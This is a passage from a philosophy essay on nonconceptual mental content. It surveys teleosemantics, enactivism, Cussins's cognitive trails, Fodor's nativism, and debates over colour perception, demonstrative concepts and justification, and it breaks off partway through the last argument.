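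The best-known objection is that evolutionary history doesn't settle whether a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a small dark pellet instead of a fly, though it seems natural to say that it does. Jerry Fodor pointed out that the small dark moving things around the frog's ancestors were nearly always flies. A mechanism for detecting flies and one for detecting small dark moving things would have fed those ancestors equally well, so their history doesn't favour either description. If the mechanism detects small dark moving things, the frog that snaps at a pellet is not mistaken.

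Millikan replies that the ancestors survived because they swallowed food, not dots, so flies explain why the mechanism spread. Karen Neander thinks this reply demands too much of the frog. If benefit determines content, then a frog that snaps at a fly carrying a deadly virus has misrepresented it, and so has a male hoverfly that chases an infertile female. Neander prefers the most basic description of what the mechanism as a whole does, which for the frog is to detect small dark moving things. On her account, snapping at a pellet is not an error, but a sick frog that snaps at a snail has made one. Hutto objects that the most basic description may concern only a pattern on the frog's retina, which would leave little reason to think that the state represents anything outside the frog. He adds that a device can malfunction without representing anything, as a heart with an irregular beat does.

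The dispute matters because a correctness condition can be no more definite than the function that fixes it. Everyone in this exchange except Fodor thinks that evolutionary history gives a frog a way to be wrong, but they disagree about whether it is wrong about a pellet. Millikan's answer seems better, because the state's function is to get the frog's digestive system something it can use, and it can't use pellets. Neander's cases show that "whatever benefited the frog" is too broad a reading of this answer. Hutto's suggestion that the frog's target is simply a fly, rather than a dot or something guaranteed to be food, is a sensible compromise.

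### Correctness without truth

Hutto uses Millikan's theory to escape his dilemma. He agrees with Cussins that an account of the simplest contents must not presuppose truth, but he doesn't see how experience alone could supply the standard such contents need. Cussins had described the worry that practice without external norms is "mere physiology and physics", but thought it overblown. Hutto thinks the worry is justified, but he also thinks natural selection can provide the norms. On his view, the simplest contents have correctness conditions that a theorist can explain without mentioning truth.

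Many defenders of teleosemantics would say that this is an account of truth. David Papineau, for example, holds that a belief's truth condition is the condition in which the belief has the biological function of being present. Hutto's "modest" version rejects this step because whether a person believes something about an object can depend on how the object is described. A person can, like Oedipus, accept a thought about something under one description and reject it under another, and we can find out which descriptions the person accepts by asking. A frog cannot accept one description of its target and reject another, so Hutto concludes that its state expresses no proposition and contains nothing that could be true.

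Hutto is sympathetic to Mark Rowlands's idea that an animal without concepts detects what its surroundings offer it. On this idea, a rattlesnake that finds a mouse detects something like "eatability, there!", though Hutto warns against treating "eatability" as a concept the snake has. He thinks a frog that snaps at a pellet has responded abnormally but hasn't mistaken the pellet for a fly, because a creature without concepts cannot misclassify anything.

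This weakens Fodor's objection, since the theorist no longer has to decide whether the frog thinks of its target as a fly or as a dot. But the theorist still has to decide whether the pellet was the right sort of thing to snap at, or the frog's state will have no correctness condition. Hutto's argument against truth conditions also depends on a Fregean view of truth, on which a state can refer to something only by presenting it in a particular way. Followers of Russell or Stalnaker already accept truth conditions that don't include ways of presenting things, and they could give a frog's state truth conditions of this kind. If so, Hutto's correctness and their truth may differ mostly in name. His more important disagreement is with Cussins, since he thinks every state with content must be able to go wrong by some standard.

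### Minds without content

Hutto later gave up the claim that these simple states have content. In *Philosophy of mind's new lease on life*, he proposed a less ambitious teleosemantics and noted that this would bring it close to enactivism, which explains minds by how organisms interact with their surroundings. He and Erik Myin then argued in *Radicalizing enactivism* (2013) that the most basic minds have no content.

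Hutto and Myin call the main obstacle to content the Hard Problem of Content. A theory that relies only on the natural sciences has to explain how some states come to be true, accurate or about something. In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), they argue that neither correlations nor structural similarities provide the norms that content requires. The rings of Crane's tree, for example, vary with its age without being right or wrong about it. Hutto and Myin accept that biological functions provide norms, but give two reasons why teleosemantics still fails.

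Hutto and Myin give two reasons for denying that a frog's internal states have content. First, if a frog's history explains why it snaps at flies and what its snapping is for, they think it adds nothing to say that an internal state represents a fly. Second, they think functions supply the wrong kind of norm. A frog's snap can fail to do what snaps are for, but content requires standards like those that speakers accept when they make claims whose correctness depends on something beyond themselves. On this view, content appears only with certain social practices. Frogs and infants have what Hutto and Myin call Ur-intentionality, which directs them at things in the world without representing those things as being any way. Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, makes a similar distinction between a state's being directed at an object and its having content.

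One advantage of Hutto and Myin's view is that it allows social practices to explain where content comes from. Taking part in a social practice requires some kind of mind, so if every mind had content, social practices could not explain its origin. Critics answer that the Hard Problem should be just as hard to solve by appeal to social practices as by appeal to natural selection. Hutto and Myin reply that they can draw on more sciences than their rivals, including anthropology and developmental psychology. This is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, but so far they have only outlined how practices produce content.

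Other objections concern the division between two kinds of mind. *From Deed to Word* argues that practices involving content are an extension of action and don't make the minds that engage in them different in kind. Carl Sachs, commenting on a summary by Hutto and Myin, worries about how the two kinds of cognition could work together. Looking at a mug and judging that it is full doesn't feel like switching between two activities, as chessboxers switch between chess and boxing. Another commenter suspects that directedness without content is as open to reinterpretation as content itself. This may be the most serious of the three objections. If it is unclear whether a frog *represents* flies or dots, it is hard to see why it would be clearer which of them its snapping is *directed at*.

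### Errors and failures

Correctness differs from success because success can also depend on luck. Suppose one bee's dance correctly points to a field full of nectar, but the wind blows the bees that follow it off course and they find nothing. Another bee's dance wrongly points to a bare field, but the wind happens to carry its followers to some flowers. The marine animal could also succeed by luck if the chemical made it register warmth and it swam forwards into warm water just beyond.

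Cussins cannot describe these cases properly if he can appeal only to whether the movement succeeds. He could instead count a state as successful when it does what such states did for the animal's ancestors, but this would bring him close to teleosemantics. Defenders of correctness conditions can describe the cases easily if they can say what fixes the conditions. Peacocke's scenarios specify a condition without explaining why a state has it, and teleosemantics explains this only to the extent that the state's function is definite.

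Hutto and Myin can also distinguish the two dances by saying that the first did what dances are for and the second did not. They would deny that calling the first dance "correct" adds any information. For bees, this is hard to refute, because "correct" and "performed its function" apply to the same dances.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a harder case for the view that nonconceptual content has no correctness conditions. Once a person has measured the lines, she has no false belief about them and can cut two pieces of string to match, but the lines still look unequal to her. The error must therefore be in her experience. In 1998, Hutto suggested that the illusion arises because similar responses normally help us detect edges in three-dimensional scenes. This may well explain why the illusion occurs, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with how the lines look to her.

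But she has concepts, so Hutto and Myin could say that the error arises only because she can compare how the lines look with what she knows about them. To answer this, their opponents would need a creature without concepts whose behaviour can similarly conflict with how things look to it. The marine animal is too simple to be an example. Whenever it registers "warm in front", the only result is a tendency to swim forwards, so nothing it does could show that its experience was wrong when its response was not.

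## How concepts could be built from nonconceptual content

Unlike the marine animal, an adult swimmer can doubt that the water ahead is warm, or wonder whether it will still be warm tomorrow. If contents like the animal's come first, there should be some way to get from them to thoughts like the swimmer's. Cussins's theory of cognitive trails is an account of how this could happen.

He needs such an account to defend his claim that experience is prior to thought, meaning roughly that we can understand experience without already understanding thought, but not the reverse. The animal's states fall well short of the generality constraint, since it has no sense of where the warmth is apart from its sense of the warmth. Suppose that states represent the world only to the extent that they approximate the generality of thoughts. "Warm in front" would then have content only as a very poor sort of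 thought, much as an everyday ruler counts as a metre long only because it matches the standard metre in Paris. We would have to explain thought before explaining the animal's experience, so experience wouldn't be prior.

Cussins thinks Evans's account is incomplete because it treats experience as input to a system that already thinks and applies concepts. Peacocke took a position similar to Evans's in 1992, holding that theorists must explain the most basic conceptual and nonconceptual contents together. Cussins wants a standard that experience can meet without reference to thought and that explains why thoughts are general. The standard has to explain how a subject comes to be separate from the things it represents. He calls this separation "S/Ojectivity" rather than objectivity because people can also think, and be wrong, about their own subjective states of mind.

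### Finding the way to a goal

Cussins begins with navigation because a theorist can test whether an animal finds its way without assuming much about what it represents. The theorist puts a system somewhere in a territory and sees whether it reaches a goal in a reasonable time without searching everywhere. The system recognises the goal by its appearance once it is close enough. It must not know how it got to its starting point, so Cussins imagines that it arrives through tunnels and climbs out of a manhole.

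The zone of competence is the set of starting points from which the system would reach the goal. Cussins defines the PD ratio, short for perspective-dependence, as follows:

PD ratio = area of the zone of competence ÷ area of the whole territory

The name is a little confusing, since a *low* ratio means that the ability depends heavily on where the system starts.

Cussins gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a robot is in a field of 100 by 100 metres and can find a goal only if it starts within 10 metres of it. Its zone of competence is a circle of about 314 square metres, and its PD ratio is 0.03. Now suppose it learns three landmarks in a line leading away from the goal, each 10 metres from the last. From anywhere within 10 metres of a landmark, it can go to that landmark, see the next one, and continue to the goal. The circles overlap, so each landmark adds only about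 191 square metres, and the PD ratio rises to 0.09.

A fourth landmark 14 metres beyond the third would add nothing, because a robot there could not see anything that leads to the goal. But if the robot also learns to search 5 metres beyond the edge of each circle without getting lost, the fourth landmark becomes part of the route and the ratio rises to about 0.20. A system that could start anywhere would have a ratio of 1. In Cussins's best case, the ratio is 1 wherever the goal is.

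This ability is plausibly connected with objectivity. Someone who can reach the station only by one route from her front door knows its location only in relation to that route. If she can get there from anywhere in town, her knowledge of its location no longer depends on where she is.

### Trails through experience

Cussins then applies the measure to experience itself. He can't take objects and places for granted here, so he starts with features such as warmth and wetness, and with ways of getting from one experience to another.

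A cognitive trail is a coordination of sensation and movement, such as reaching out and grasping a mug. A single reach is over in a second, but the trail persists and makes it easier to find the way next time. Cussins counts trails as both experiential and environmental, and identifies them with the abilities that specify nonconceptual content. The intersections of trails are the landmarks of experience, where it becomes easier to switch from one coordination to another. For example, someone pressing on a stone reaches a stage where it is easy to grasp, and someone grasping it reaches a stage where it is easy to pick up.

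Trails can also influence nearby points that aren't on them, as groups of stones on a Go board influence the empty points around them. If the influence is strong enough, the organism can get where it needs to be from any point in the region. The trails then "dominate" the region, which has a high PD ratio. An infant who can grasp a mug only by the rim, and only when it is upright, has few trails and is easily lost. After months of handling mugs, the infant can recover from almost any starting point, whether the mug is upside down, half hidden or in the other hand.

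This helps to explain how error becomes possible. Suppose an animal can identify a certain place only by its thick, leafy wood. If the wood is gone, the animal fails to identify the place, but it isn't mistaken about it. If it can also identify the place by features that are damp and brown, it can do so without the leaves, and it begins to make sense to say that it is wrong about them. The more trails lead to the place, the more sense this makes. The marine animal has no second way of identifying anything, which is a good explanation of why it seems so hard to find a mistake in its experience.

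Cussins rejects the idea that a concept is just a content with a PD ratio of 1, though he finds it tempting. Fully general thought would still be at the top of the scale, so theorists would again be judging experience by how closely it approaches thought. He also thinks that knowing one's way around isn't enough for ascribing one property to several things. In an example he adapts from the linguist George Lakoff, someone thinks that four people are angry. She imagines John quivering, Jack with something hot rising inside him, Joan letting off steam and Jill smouldering for days. She may know her way around each image perfectly, but that doesn't explain why she takes all four people to have the same property instead of treating, for example, fuming and smouldering as two different emotions.

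### Cameras, baboons and judges

According to Cussins, the example lacks stabilization, which means treating a whole network of abilities as one unit, typically by naming it. He takes the idea from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who also calls it black-boxing.

Latour's example is the Kodak camera. Early photographers opened their cameras, did their own coating and developing, and made their own paper. The later automatic camera had many more parts and relied on a much larger commercial network, but its owner could use it as a single thing and couldn't open it without breaking it.

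Baboons have to manage without much stabilization. Cussins draws on Shirley Strum's account of how they negotiate their relationships, largely through physical closeness. A male and a female may reach copulation in three steps. If another male is interested, the first male has to deal with both the female and his rival, and perhaps recruit allies, and each new bargain upsets the earlier ones. Cussins compares this to carrying a fragile vase on a chair through a narrow doorway while several friends shout instructions. By contrast, he can phone a banker in England and have money sent to California. The transfer involves more people and institutions than there are baboons in any troop, but he doesn't have to keep track of them.

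A predicate can work like the casing of the automatic camera. Cussins understands the sentence "My cousin Harry is a judge" without thinking about what judges are, because Harry is mature, cautious and sometimes in the newspapers. Then a young Frenchman said his girlfriend, who was in her early twenties, was training to be a judge. Cussins assumed the man was using the wrong English word. But people can train to be judges in France, so Cussins had to rework his understanding of what a judge is. He came to see how the girlfriend could have the same property as Harry, so he denies that he acquired a second concept, judge-in-France.

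Cussins proposes to measure stabilization by how often people can understand sentences containing a predicate without this sort of reworking. If someone managed it for 95 of 100 sentences about judges (also invented figures), the ratio would be 0.95. He describes a ratio of undisturbed to disturbed cases, which would be 19 here, but he also says that it varies between 0 and 1, so he presumably means the undisturbed share of all cases. He had first thought of multiplying the mental effort that a stabilization saves by how hard it is to undo, but he came to doubt that this was the right measure for explaining predication and truth.

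A stabilized network can also become a single point in a higher-level network. Cussins thinks there are many levels between an animal's representing a zone of things to avoid bumping into and representing a tree on a hillside. But he doesn't claim that every child must start at the lowest level.

### Two dimensions and a cycle

An experience can be high in either PD ratio or stabilization and low in the other. Pain is well stabilized, since it has a familiar name that people apply without difficulty, but its PD ratio is low because an experience of pain doesn't present something public that one could encounter again from another position. Practised bodily postures can have a high PD ratio but be poorly stabilized. A dancer might reliably get into a contorted position, recognise it from the inside and see it in somebody else, yet have no word for it. Cussins thinks that until someone stabilizes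 such an experience, nothing determines whether it will become the basis of a concept, such as that of being twisted, or of a whole thought, such as that the left arm is twisted.

If we plot stabilization against PD ratio, generality increases along the diagonal, where both increase together, and the most general thoughts are in the top right corner. Evans's constraint describes these thoughts well, but Cussins complains that philosophers have treated it as the standard for all content, which makes pain and posture look like failed thoughts.

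On Cussins's account, as someone learns to get around a new domain, the PD ratio rises, and it becomes useful to stabilize what they have learned with a name. When circumstances or their goals later change, the old trails no longer lead where they need to go, so they have to undo the stabilization, lay new trails and stabilize the result, as Cussins did with his concept of a judge. On the graph this looks like a spiral, and he identifies objectivity with the ability to spiral "appropriately", not with reaching the corner. He also gives his own work as an example. The terms of his 1990 theory helped at first, but after he published it they made it harder to say new things, so he had to take the theory apart before he could write the 1992 paper.

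This is a plausible description of how people revise their concepts, but a lot depends on the word "appropriately". Suppose someone hears about the Frenchwoman and concludes that a judge is anyone who works in a court. She has also undone a stabilization, laid new trails and stabilized the result. One could say her new understanding is worse because court clerks aren't judges, but this appeals to the truth about judges, which the theory was supposed to help explain. Cussins could say instead that she will soon get lost in conversations about courts, but then the standard would be practical success, which can be due to luck.

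### Measuring the territory

A PD ratio is one area divided by another, and areas belong to objective space. An explanation of objectivity looks circular if it needs a map of the territory from the start.

The charge fails if it is about the system. The theorist needs a map to work out the robot's score, but the robot doesn't, just as the photograph of a red ball doesn't need the concepts in Evans's formula. Glennerster and Stazicker (2017) propose that perception and action in a three-dimensional world might not require any coordinate frame, centred on either the body or the surroundings. Instead, the brain repeatedly compares its current state with something like a long look-up table and chooses an output, often a movement. Such a system could perhaps score highly without containing anything like a map.

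On a common reading, Evans held that thinking of a material object depends on being able to identify it by its position in an objective frame of reference, one with no point of view. In *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought*, Cussins examines this idea by imagining a "Fregean Angel", a creature whose thought is wholly objective. The Angel could not distinguish two identical triangles by noticing that one is on its left. It would need its entire world laid out before it inside a fixed border, like shapes in a drawing, and human beings are not in that position. Cussins suggests that a workable frame must depend partly on the objects located in it and must not itself be part of our thoughts. Villagers, for instance, might locate everything by the church, the bridge and the mill without any notion of a grid behind them. If he is right, a subject can begin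 to think about things before it has a grasp of objective space.

However, Cussins hopes to explain the separation of mind and world itself, not just how a creature comes to grasp it, and the theorist's map is more of a problem for that purpose. In the field, someone can measure the 10,000 square metres that form the denominator of the score. Experience has no such boundary. Its landmarks are intersections of trails and its other points are *possible* landmarks, so the theorist would have to know how many landmarks were possible before any trails existed. Even in the field, the score depends heavily on the choice of territory, which Cussins lets vary with the system's circumstances. If the robot with three landmarks never had to leave the 888 square metres around them, its score would be 1 instead of 0.09.

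The ratio also doesn't measure how the system finds its way. Suppose every possible goal has a lamp on it that is visible from the whole field, and a robot drives toward whichever lamp we tell it to. It scores 1 for every goal, but it has no more idea than the marine animal does that places exist when it isn't perceiving them. Cussins says only that a high PD ratio is necessary for generality, so this case doesn't refute him. But it suggests that what matters is having many routes that cross, which the ratio doesn't measure.

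Chrisley and Holland (1994), in *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology*, show what a more usable measure might look like. They wanted to know whether a small network that learns maps was becoming more objective. Their score is high if the network's internal codes for the same place affect its predictions similarly and its codes for different places affect them differently. Measuring only whether the codes converge wouldn't be enough, because they had found that codes can converge merely because two places look alike. The score can be calculated, though again the researchers need to know where the network actually is.

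Nobody has a comparable procedure for experience in general, or for stabilization. There is no obvious list of sentences about judges to count, and a lawyer would have to rework fewer of them than a child would. Beyond navigation, both of Cussins's ratios are only analogies for now, and his graph does not plot data. His main argument can survive this, because the examples of pain and posture only require us to say that one content is more stable than another, or less dependent on perspective.

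### Fodor's nativism and Shea's reply

Fodor first argued in 1975 that nobody can build a genuinely new concept by learning. He assumed that learning consists of testing hypotheses. A child who tests the hypothesis that birds have feathers must already be able to think that birds have feathers, so learning can only combine concepts the child already has. Fodor also argued that most concepts we express with single words are not combinations of simpler ones, because few of these words have good definitions. If he is right, most of these concepts must be innate, including, it seems, the concept of a carburettor.

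Hutto points out that even if Fodor were right about individuals, his view would not explain where innate concepts come from. Chrisley and Holland similarly argue that if no individual develops objective ways of representing space, there must still be some account of how the species did.

Fodor later softened his view. In 1998 he allowed that perhaps only a disposition to acquire each concept is innate. By 2008 he accepted that people sometimes get from a stereotype to a concept by an automatic process that isn't hypothesis testing, but he still thought that innate constraints determine how the process works.

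Other critics had already argued that existing representations can help cause a new one without becoming parts of it. For example, someone might notice the typical features of an unfamiliar animal and link them to a new mental symbol. Shea goes further in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, rejecting the assumption that a psychological process can produce a new representation only through a transition that makes sense in light of the contents of the old ones.

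One of Shea's examples is NETtalk, a neural network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to convert English text into representations of its pronunciation. The network had a hidden layer of units between its input and output, and the connections of these units began with random or arbitrary strengths. The units' activity correlated with features of the text from the start, but correlation alone isn't enough for representation, as with the rings of Crane's tree. Training adjusted the connections to reduce errors in the output. Afterwards, the patterns of activity in the hidden layer fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, and later processing used the difference. The input units represented text throughout, but nothing defined a vowel as a complicated kind of text, and the network didn't infer the new contents from the old ones. Shea argues that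 the groups count as new representations on two theories of content, one of which is Fodor's own.

His other example is the ability to recognise a face. Within half an hour of birth, infants prefer to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that this bias is innate and that it supplies a second system with the views it needs to learn individual faces. An infant who often sees one person comes to recognise that person from different angles. This counts as learning because the second system picks up statistical regularities in how the person looks, which it can get only from seeing that person. A bump on the head would not count as learning, even if it somehow had the same result.

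Shea's reply to Fodor succeeds, since a single case is enough to show that a mind can acquire a new representation without inferring it from others. It helps Cussins less, because Shea starts with correlations that have no content and takes a world of faces and sounds for granted, whereas Cussins starts with experiences that already have content and tries to explain how subject and world come to be separated. The vowel group in NETtalk also isn't a concept by any demanding standard, because the network can't combine it with anything to form a thought. Shea uses concepts and simpler representations interchangeably, which is fair because Fodor's argument would apply to both, but Cussins also has to explain how contents acquire parts that a thinker can reuse.

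Stabilization is supposed to build concepts from nonconceptual content, and in Cussins's account of predication, names and predicates do the stabilizing. A child can learn the word "judge" from people who already have the concept, but the first people to have any concepts could not have acquired them this way. Cussins says that naming is only one way to stabilize a network of trails, and that cognitively sophisticated animals stabilize theirs too. He doesn't explain how an animal without words could do it.

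## Human perception and the reasons it gives for judgement

Adults have many concepts, so for them the question is whether they can see things they have no concepts for. Suppose Ana is choosing paint and holds up two red chips that differ slightly. She can see the difference, but she has no name for either shade, and if she saw one alone she would just call it red. Evans thought this was normal. He doubted that people have as many colour concepts as shades they can tell apart, and he took experience to be more fine-grained than thought.

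Estimates of how many colours people can tell apart seem to support him. Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, cites estimates of about ten million, while English has eleven basic colour words. *Why Some Colors Appear More Memorable Than Others* (Bae, Olkkonen and colleagues, 2015) uses a lower estimate of a million, which is still far more than eleven. Mandik points out that counting single words underestimates people's stock of concepts, because they can also combine concepts, as in "more red than orange". But Ana seems to see the difference between the chips before she has worked out any such description.

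### "That shade"

McDowell replies that Ana does have a concept of each shade. She can look at one chip and think of its colour as "that shade", a concept "exactly as fine-grained as the experience" (quoted in Ablondi 2002, *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content*). Philosophers call such concepts demonstrative because they pick something out by pointing to it. On this view, when Ana sees the chip and judges that it is red, she moves from a very specific concept to a less specific one, and no nonconceptual content is involved.

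McDowell adds that a concept must be usable in more than one thought, so Ana must be able to think of the shade for at least a short time after the chip is gone. Otherwise she would be like the man in Wittgenstein's example who says he knows how tall he is and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it.

In *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, Kelly (2001) uses this condition to argue against McDowell. Suppose a woman can always tell two similar greens apart side by side. An examiner then shows her one of them ten times and asks each time whether it is the one that was on the left. She says yes five times and no five times. She cannot recognise the shade, so by McDowell's condition she has no concept of it, even though she could see how it differed from the other. Kelly thinks this is common, as when people drop two similar paint chips and can't tell which one they had just decided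 to buy. But his argument requires only that such a person be possible, because McDowell and Brewer claim that experience *must* be conceptual if it is to support beliefs.

They could give up the condition. Kelly himself isn't convinced by McDowell's reason for it. While Ana is looking at the chip, she can think that its colour is darker than an apple and lighter than a Burgundy, so she is already using the concept in several thoughts. Kelly still keeps the condition because he thinks that if someone saw the same triangle ten times and denied half the time that it had the shape she saw earlier, we would have to conclude that she didn't know what shape it was.

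Chuard (2006), in *Demonstrative Concepts Without Re-Identification*, argues against Kelly that someone can have a demonstrative concept without being able to re-identify what it picks out. In an example that Mandik quotes, a woman has lost all memory of her own life but kept her general knowledge. She can't say whether the triangle in front of her has the shape she saw a moment ago, yet she can see that it is a triangle. The example works for the concept of a triangle, which she mastered long ago, but is less convincing for "that shade", because she has no earlier mastery of the shade.

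Peacocke accepts that a demonstrative concept might last only as long as the experience, but he objects that such concepts depend on experience and so can't be what it consists of. A museum visitor who looks at a vase and thinks "that is beautiful" may mean its colour and not its shape. She doesn't need the concept of colour to make her thought definite, because the thought is linked to the way the colour looks to her. So one has to mention that look to say which concept she is using. Peacocke also notes that a recognitional concept could not explain how a shade looks the first time someone sees it, even if human memory were perfect.

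Brewer answers that seeing the shade simply is being in a state whose content includes "that shade", so the experience does not come first and produce the concept. This avoids the circle, but it restates the conceptualist view without giving a new reason to believe it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even if Ana could form a demonstrative concept for everything she sees, this would only remove an objection to conceptualism. A conceptualist also has to show that she could not have had the experience without the concept.

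### How well people remember a shade

Kelly's argument depends on people being able to distinguish shades more finely than they can remember them. The philosopher Diana Raffman had argued in 1995 that they can. Block cites her on pitch in *Just noticeable differences*. Even people with absolute pitch can identify only about 100 pitches, but they can tell many thousands apart.

Studies of colour memory typically compare the matches people make while a sample is in view with those they make from memory. Pérez-Carpinell and colleagues (1998), in *Color Memory Matching*, tested two groups of 50 observers on ten colours, using 200 standard colour chips. Mandik cites this study as evidence that some pairs of colours are easy to distinguish side by side but not after a delay. Camps, Pérez-Carpinell and Trottini, in *Color memory in children*, compared 50 children aged 9 to 11 with 50 young adults.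 In both groups, the colours people chose from memory were further from the sample, on average, than those they chose with it in view.

Bae and colleagues measured the loss over a delay of 0.9 seconds. They used 180 hues of equal lightness, spaced 2 degrees apart around a colour circle. Some participants clicked on the matching hue while the sample was still on the screen. Others saw the sample for a tenth of a second and picked its hue from the circle after the delay. Precision in the table is the inverse of the variance of the matches, so a higher figure means the matches were closer together. Bias is how far the average match was from the true hue.

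| | Sample in view | After 0.9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 3 |
| Matches per hue | 64 | 60 |
| Precision | 38.39 | 20.56 |
| Average bias | 2.84° | 5.61° |

Precision fell by almost half, and the average bias grew to nearly three steps around the circle. Part of the loss may have come from the participants who matched from memory seeing the sample for only a tenth of a second. There were also few participants, though they made many matches. The task is usually harder outside the laboratory because people often have to match colours between different surroundings as well as after a delay, as Allred and Olkkonen (2015) note in *The effect of memory and context changes on color matches*.

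These results partly support McDowell. A precision of 20.56 corresponds to a typical scatter of about 13 degrees, whereas participants in a related experiment needed only six colour words for nearly the whole circle. So a second after a colour disappears, people still remember it much more specifically than as "blue" or "green". However, their memory is less specific than their perception was, and Kelly's argument requires only this difference.

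The matches also drifted away from the boundaries between colours and toward typical examples. For instance, people tended to match a greenish blue with a bluer one. The drift was smaller, but still present, when the sample stayed in view. Bae and colleagues conclude that people represent a colour both as a particular hue and as a member of a category. A conceptualist might cite the category as support, but people seem to have no concept for the particular hue.

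Mandik offers a different explanation of the memory results. Perhaps people fail to distinguish two blues seen one after the other because the two look exactly the same when seen alone. Each looks light blue, and one looks darker than the other only when they are side by side. The viewer has the concepts "light blue" and "darker than", so she can conceive of everything in both experiences. Surroundings do affect how colours look, and can make the same chip look grey or bright yellow. But Mandik admits that an experiment designed to control for such effects poses a problem for the simplest version of his explanation, and he revises it.

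Block gives some support to the idea that people can detect a difference without having two different perceptions. Two guitar strings that are very slightly out of tune produce a pulsing sound when played together, even though a listener might hear no difference between the notes played separately. Similarly, two colours may show a visible edge where they touch but look identical a short distance apart. Ana could therefore be tested with a gap between the chips. If she can still tell them apart, she is not relying on the edge and is probably seeing two shades, although Block warns that people may overestimate how precise each of their perceptions is because they are so good at noticing differences.

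### Waterfalls, wine and sunlit walls

Another argument for nonconceptual content, made by Crane in 1988, relies on an illusion rather than on how finely people see. After watching a waterfall for a while, a person who looks at something stationary sees it as moving, though it also seems to stay where it is. Crane argued that this experience presents the same thing as both moving and not moving. Since nobody can have a belief with such contradictory content, he concluded that the experience's content is not conceptual.

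The illusion is good evidence that seeing is not a kind of believing, but that is not enough to support Crane's conclusion. The thought that a rock is both moving and not moving consists of ordinary concepts, and a person has to understand it to reject it. Contradictory content can therefore be conceptual. A conceptualist can say that the illusion presents conceptual content that the viewer refuses to believe.

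In *Enzo and Me*, Roskies (2004) argues that if concepts limit what people can perceive, it is hard to explain how they learn new concepts from experience. She imagines a beginner and an expert tasting the same wine. The expert notices tannins, cassis and butterscotch, while the beginner notices only a wonderful, complex red wine. If concepts limit what people can taste, the beginner's experience contains no cassis. It is then hard to see how she could learn to recognise cassis by tasting wine, since she would need the concept before she could have the experience that teaches it to her. Roskies thinks conceptualists would have to say that such concepts are innate. She adds that they can't avoid the problem by appealing to a demonstrative concept such as "that taste", because people form a new demonstrative concept by attending to something their experience already presents.

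Conceptualists can avoid positing innate concepts. As Shea argued against Fodor, a mind can acquire a new representation by a process that doesn't draw on the contents of its old ones. Repeated tasting might gradually change the beginner's brain until she can both taste cassis and think about it. But then she would have had no grounds for applying the new concept while she was learning it. Peacocke describes someone learning what a pyramid is from examples. What the learner sees seems to give her a good reason to apply the word to the next pyramid, and it couldn't do this if pyramids looked like nothing in particular to her until she had learned the concept.

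Kelly's other argument concerns lighting. Someone looking at a white wall partly in the sun sees that it is the same colour all over, yet the sunlit and shaded parts don't look exactly alike. "That colour" refers to the same colour in both cases, so it cannot capture the difference. Peacocke agrees that perception has nonconceptual content, but he rejects this argument because the viewer can also think of one part of the wall as better lit. Most adults seem able to do this, but that leaves open whether a person needs the concept of lighting to see the difference. A toddler who moves to the sunny end of the room probably doesn't have that concept.

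### Block on seeing and thinking

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Block argues from experiments in psychology and neuroscience that perception is nonconceptual by nature. He also claims that it is iconic, meaning roughly that perceptual representations are more like pictures than sentences. Thought may sometimes use pictures, but it doesn't have to.

Block's argument about colour relies on infants, who perceive colours in categories but, he argues, do not normally use colour concepts. So there can be a perceptual category of red that is not the concept "red", and he extends this point to adults. If he is right, fineness of grain is a side issue. Ana's chip could look red to her, as well as a very particular red, without her concept "red" playing any part in how it looks.

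Block thinks a perception and a thought can present the same thing, or nearly the same thing, in different formats, as a map and a sentence can both present a town as lying north of a river. He doesn't think this difference in format gives perception a special kind of content. His position is close to the state view, on which perceptions differ from beliefs in what they require of their subjects. Conceptualists can draw a similar distinction between perception and thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Settegast argued in 2023 that thought presents its contents through language and experience presents the same contents through its sensory character. Settegast takes those contents to be conceptual, so he and Block could agree that perception and thought present their contents differently and still disagree about whether perception requires concepts.

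The evidence about infants is directly relevant to that disagreement, but only for colour. It is harder to extend to the perception of objects, where Quilty-Dunn argues for conceptual representations but Block holds that all perception is iconic. Someone could accept Block's account of how a mug's colour looks and Quilty-Dunn's account of how the mug looks like a single object.

### When beliefs affect what people see

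Cognitive penetration, in which what people think or know changes what they perceive, is another threat to the view that perception is nonconceptual. If a grey picture of a banana looks slightly yellow to people who know that bananas are yellow, the concept of a banana may seem to be part of their experience.

Raftopoulos and Müller (2006), in *The Phenomenal Content of Experience*, hold that perception has nonconceptual content if and only if some of its mechanisms pick up information without help from the viewer's concepts. They use neuroscience to look for these mechanisms. Signals from the eye reach the first visual area of the cortex in about 40 milliseconds. Visual areas then exchange signals with one another, and areas involved in thought and action join in only later. Raftopoulos and Müller think a person can be aware of the results of this exchange before being able to report them.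 On their account, nonconceptual content includes colour, motion, size, orientation and the shape of visible surfaces, but not an object's full three-dimensional shape, because the brain draws on stored knowledge to work that out.

This is a useful way to find candidates for nonconceptual content, but it makes the condition too strict. A belief can affect an experience without supplying any part of its content. If the banana looks slightly yellow, a plain card could look the same shade to someone who has never heard of bananas. Knowledge about bananas would explain why the viewer has this experience, but nobody would need the concept of a banana to have an experience with the same colour content. Fiona Macpherson has similarly argued that at least one form of cognitive penetration is compatible with nonconceptual content.

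Block also accepts that thought often influences perception, for example through attention, but he doesn't think this removes the difference between them. He doubts that the effect of remembered colours, as in the banana example, is cognitive penetration.

### Whether only conceptual content can be a reason

McDowell and Brewer are concerned with justification, and have never claimed that experience feels conceptual. When Ana judges that the mug in front of her is full, her experience gives her a reason for that judgement. A blow to the head might cause the same belief, but it would not give her a reason to hold it. McDowell thinks that experience can give her a reason only if its content is conceptual, because rational relations hold only between conceptual contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Byrne used similar reasoning in 2020 to argue that perception must be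 conceptual.

Bengson, Grube and Korman (2011), in *A New Framework for Conceptualism*, give a clear version of the argument. For an experience to justify a belief, two things must be true:

- The experience must be able to stand in a justifying relation to the belief. They think this requires it to have a proposition as its content, as beliefs do.
- The subject must grasp that content. They think this requires her to have a concept for everything the experience represents.

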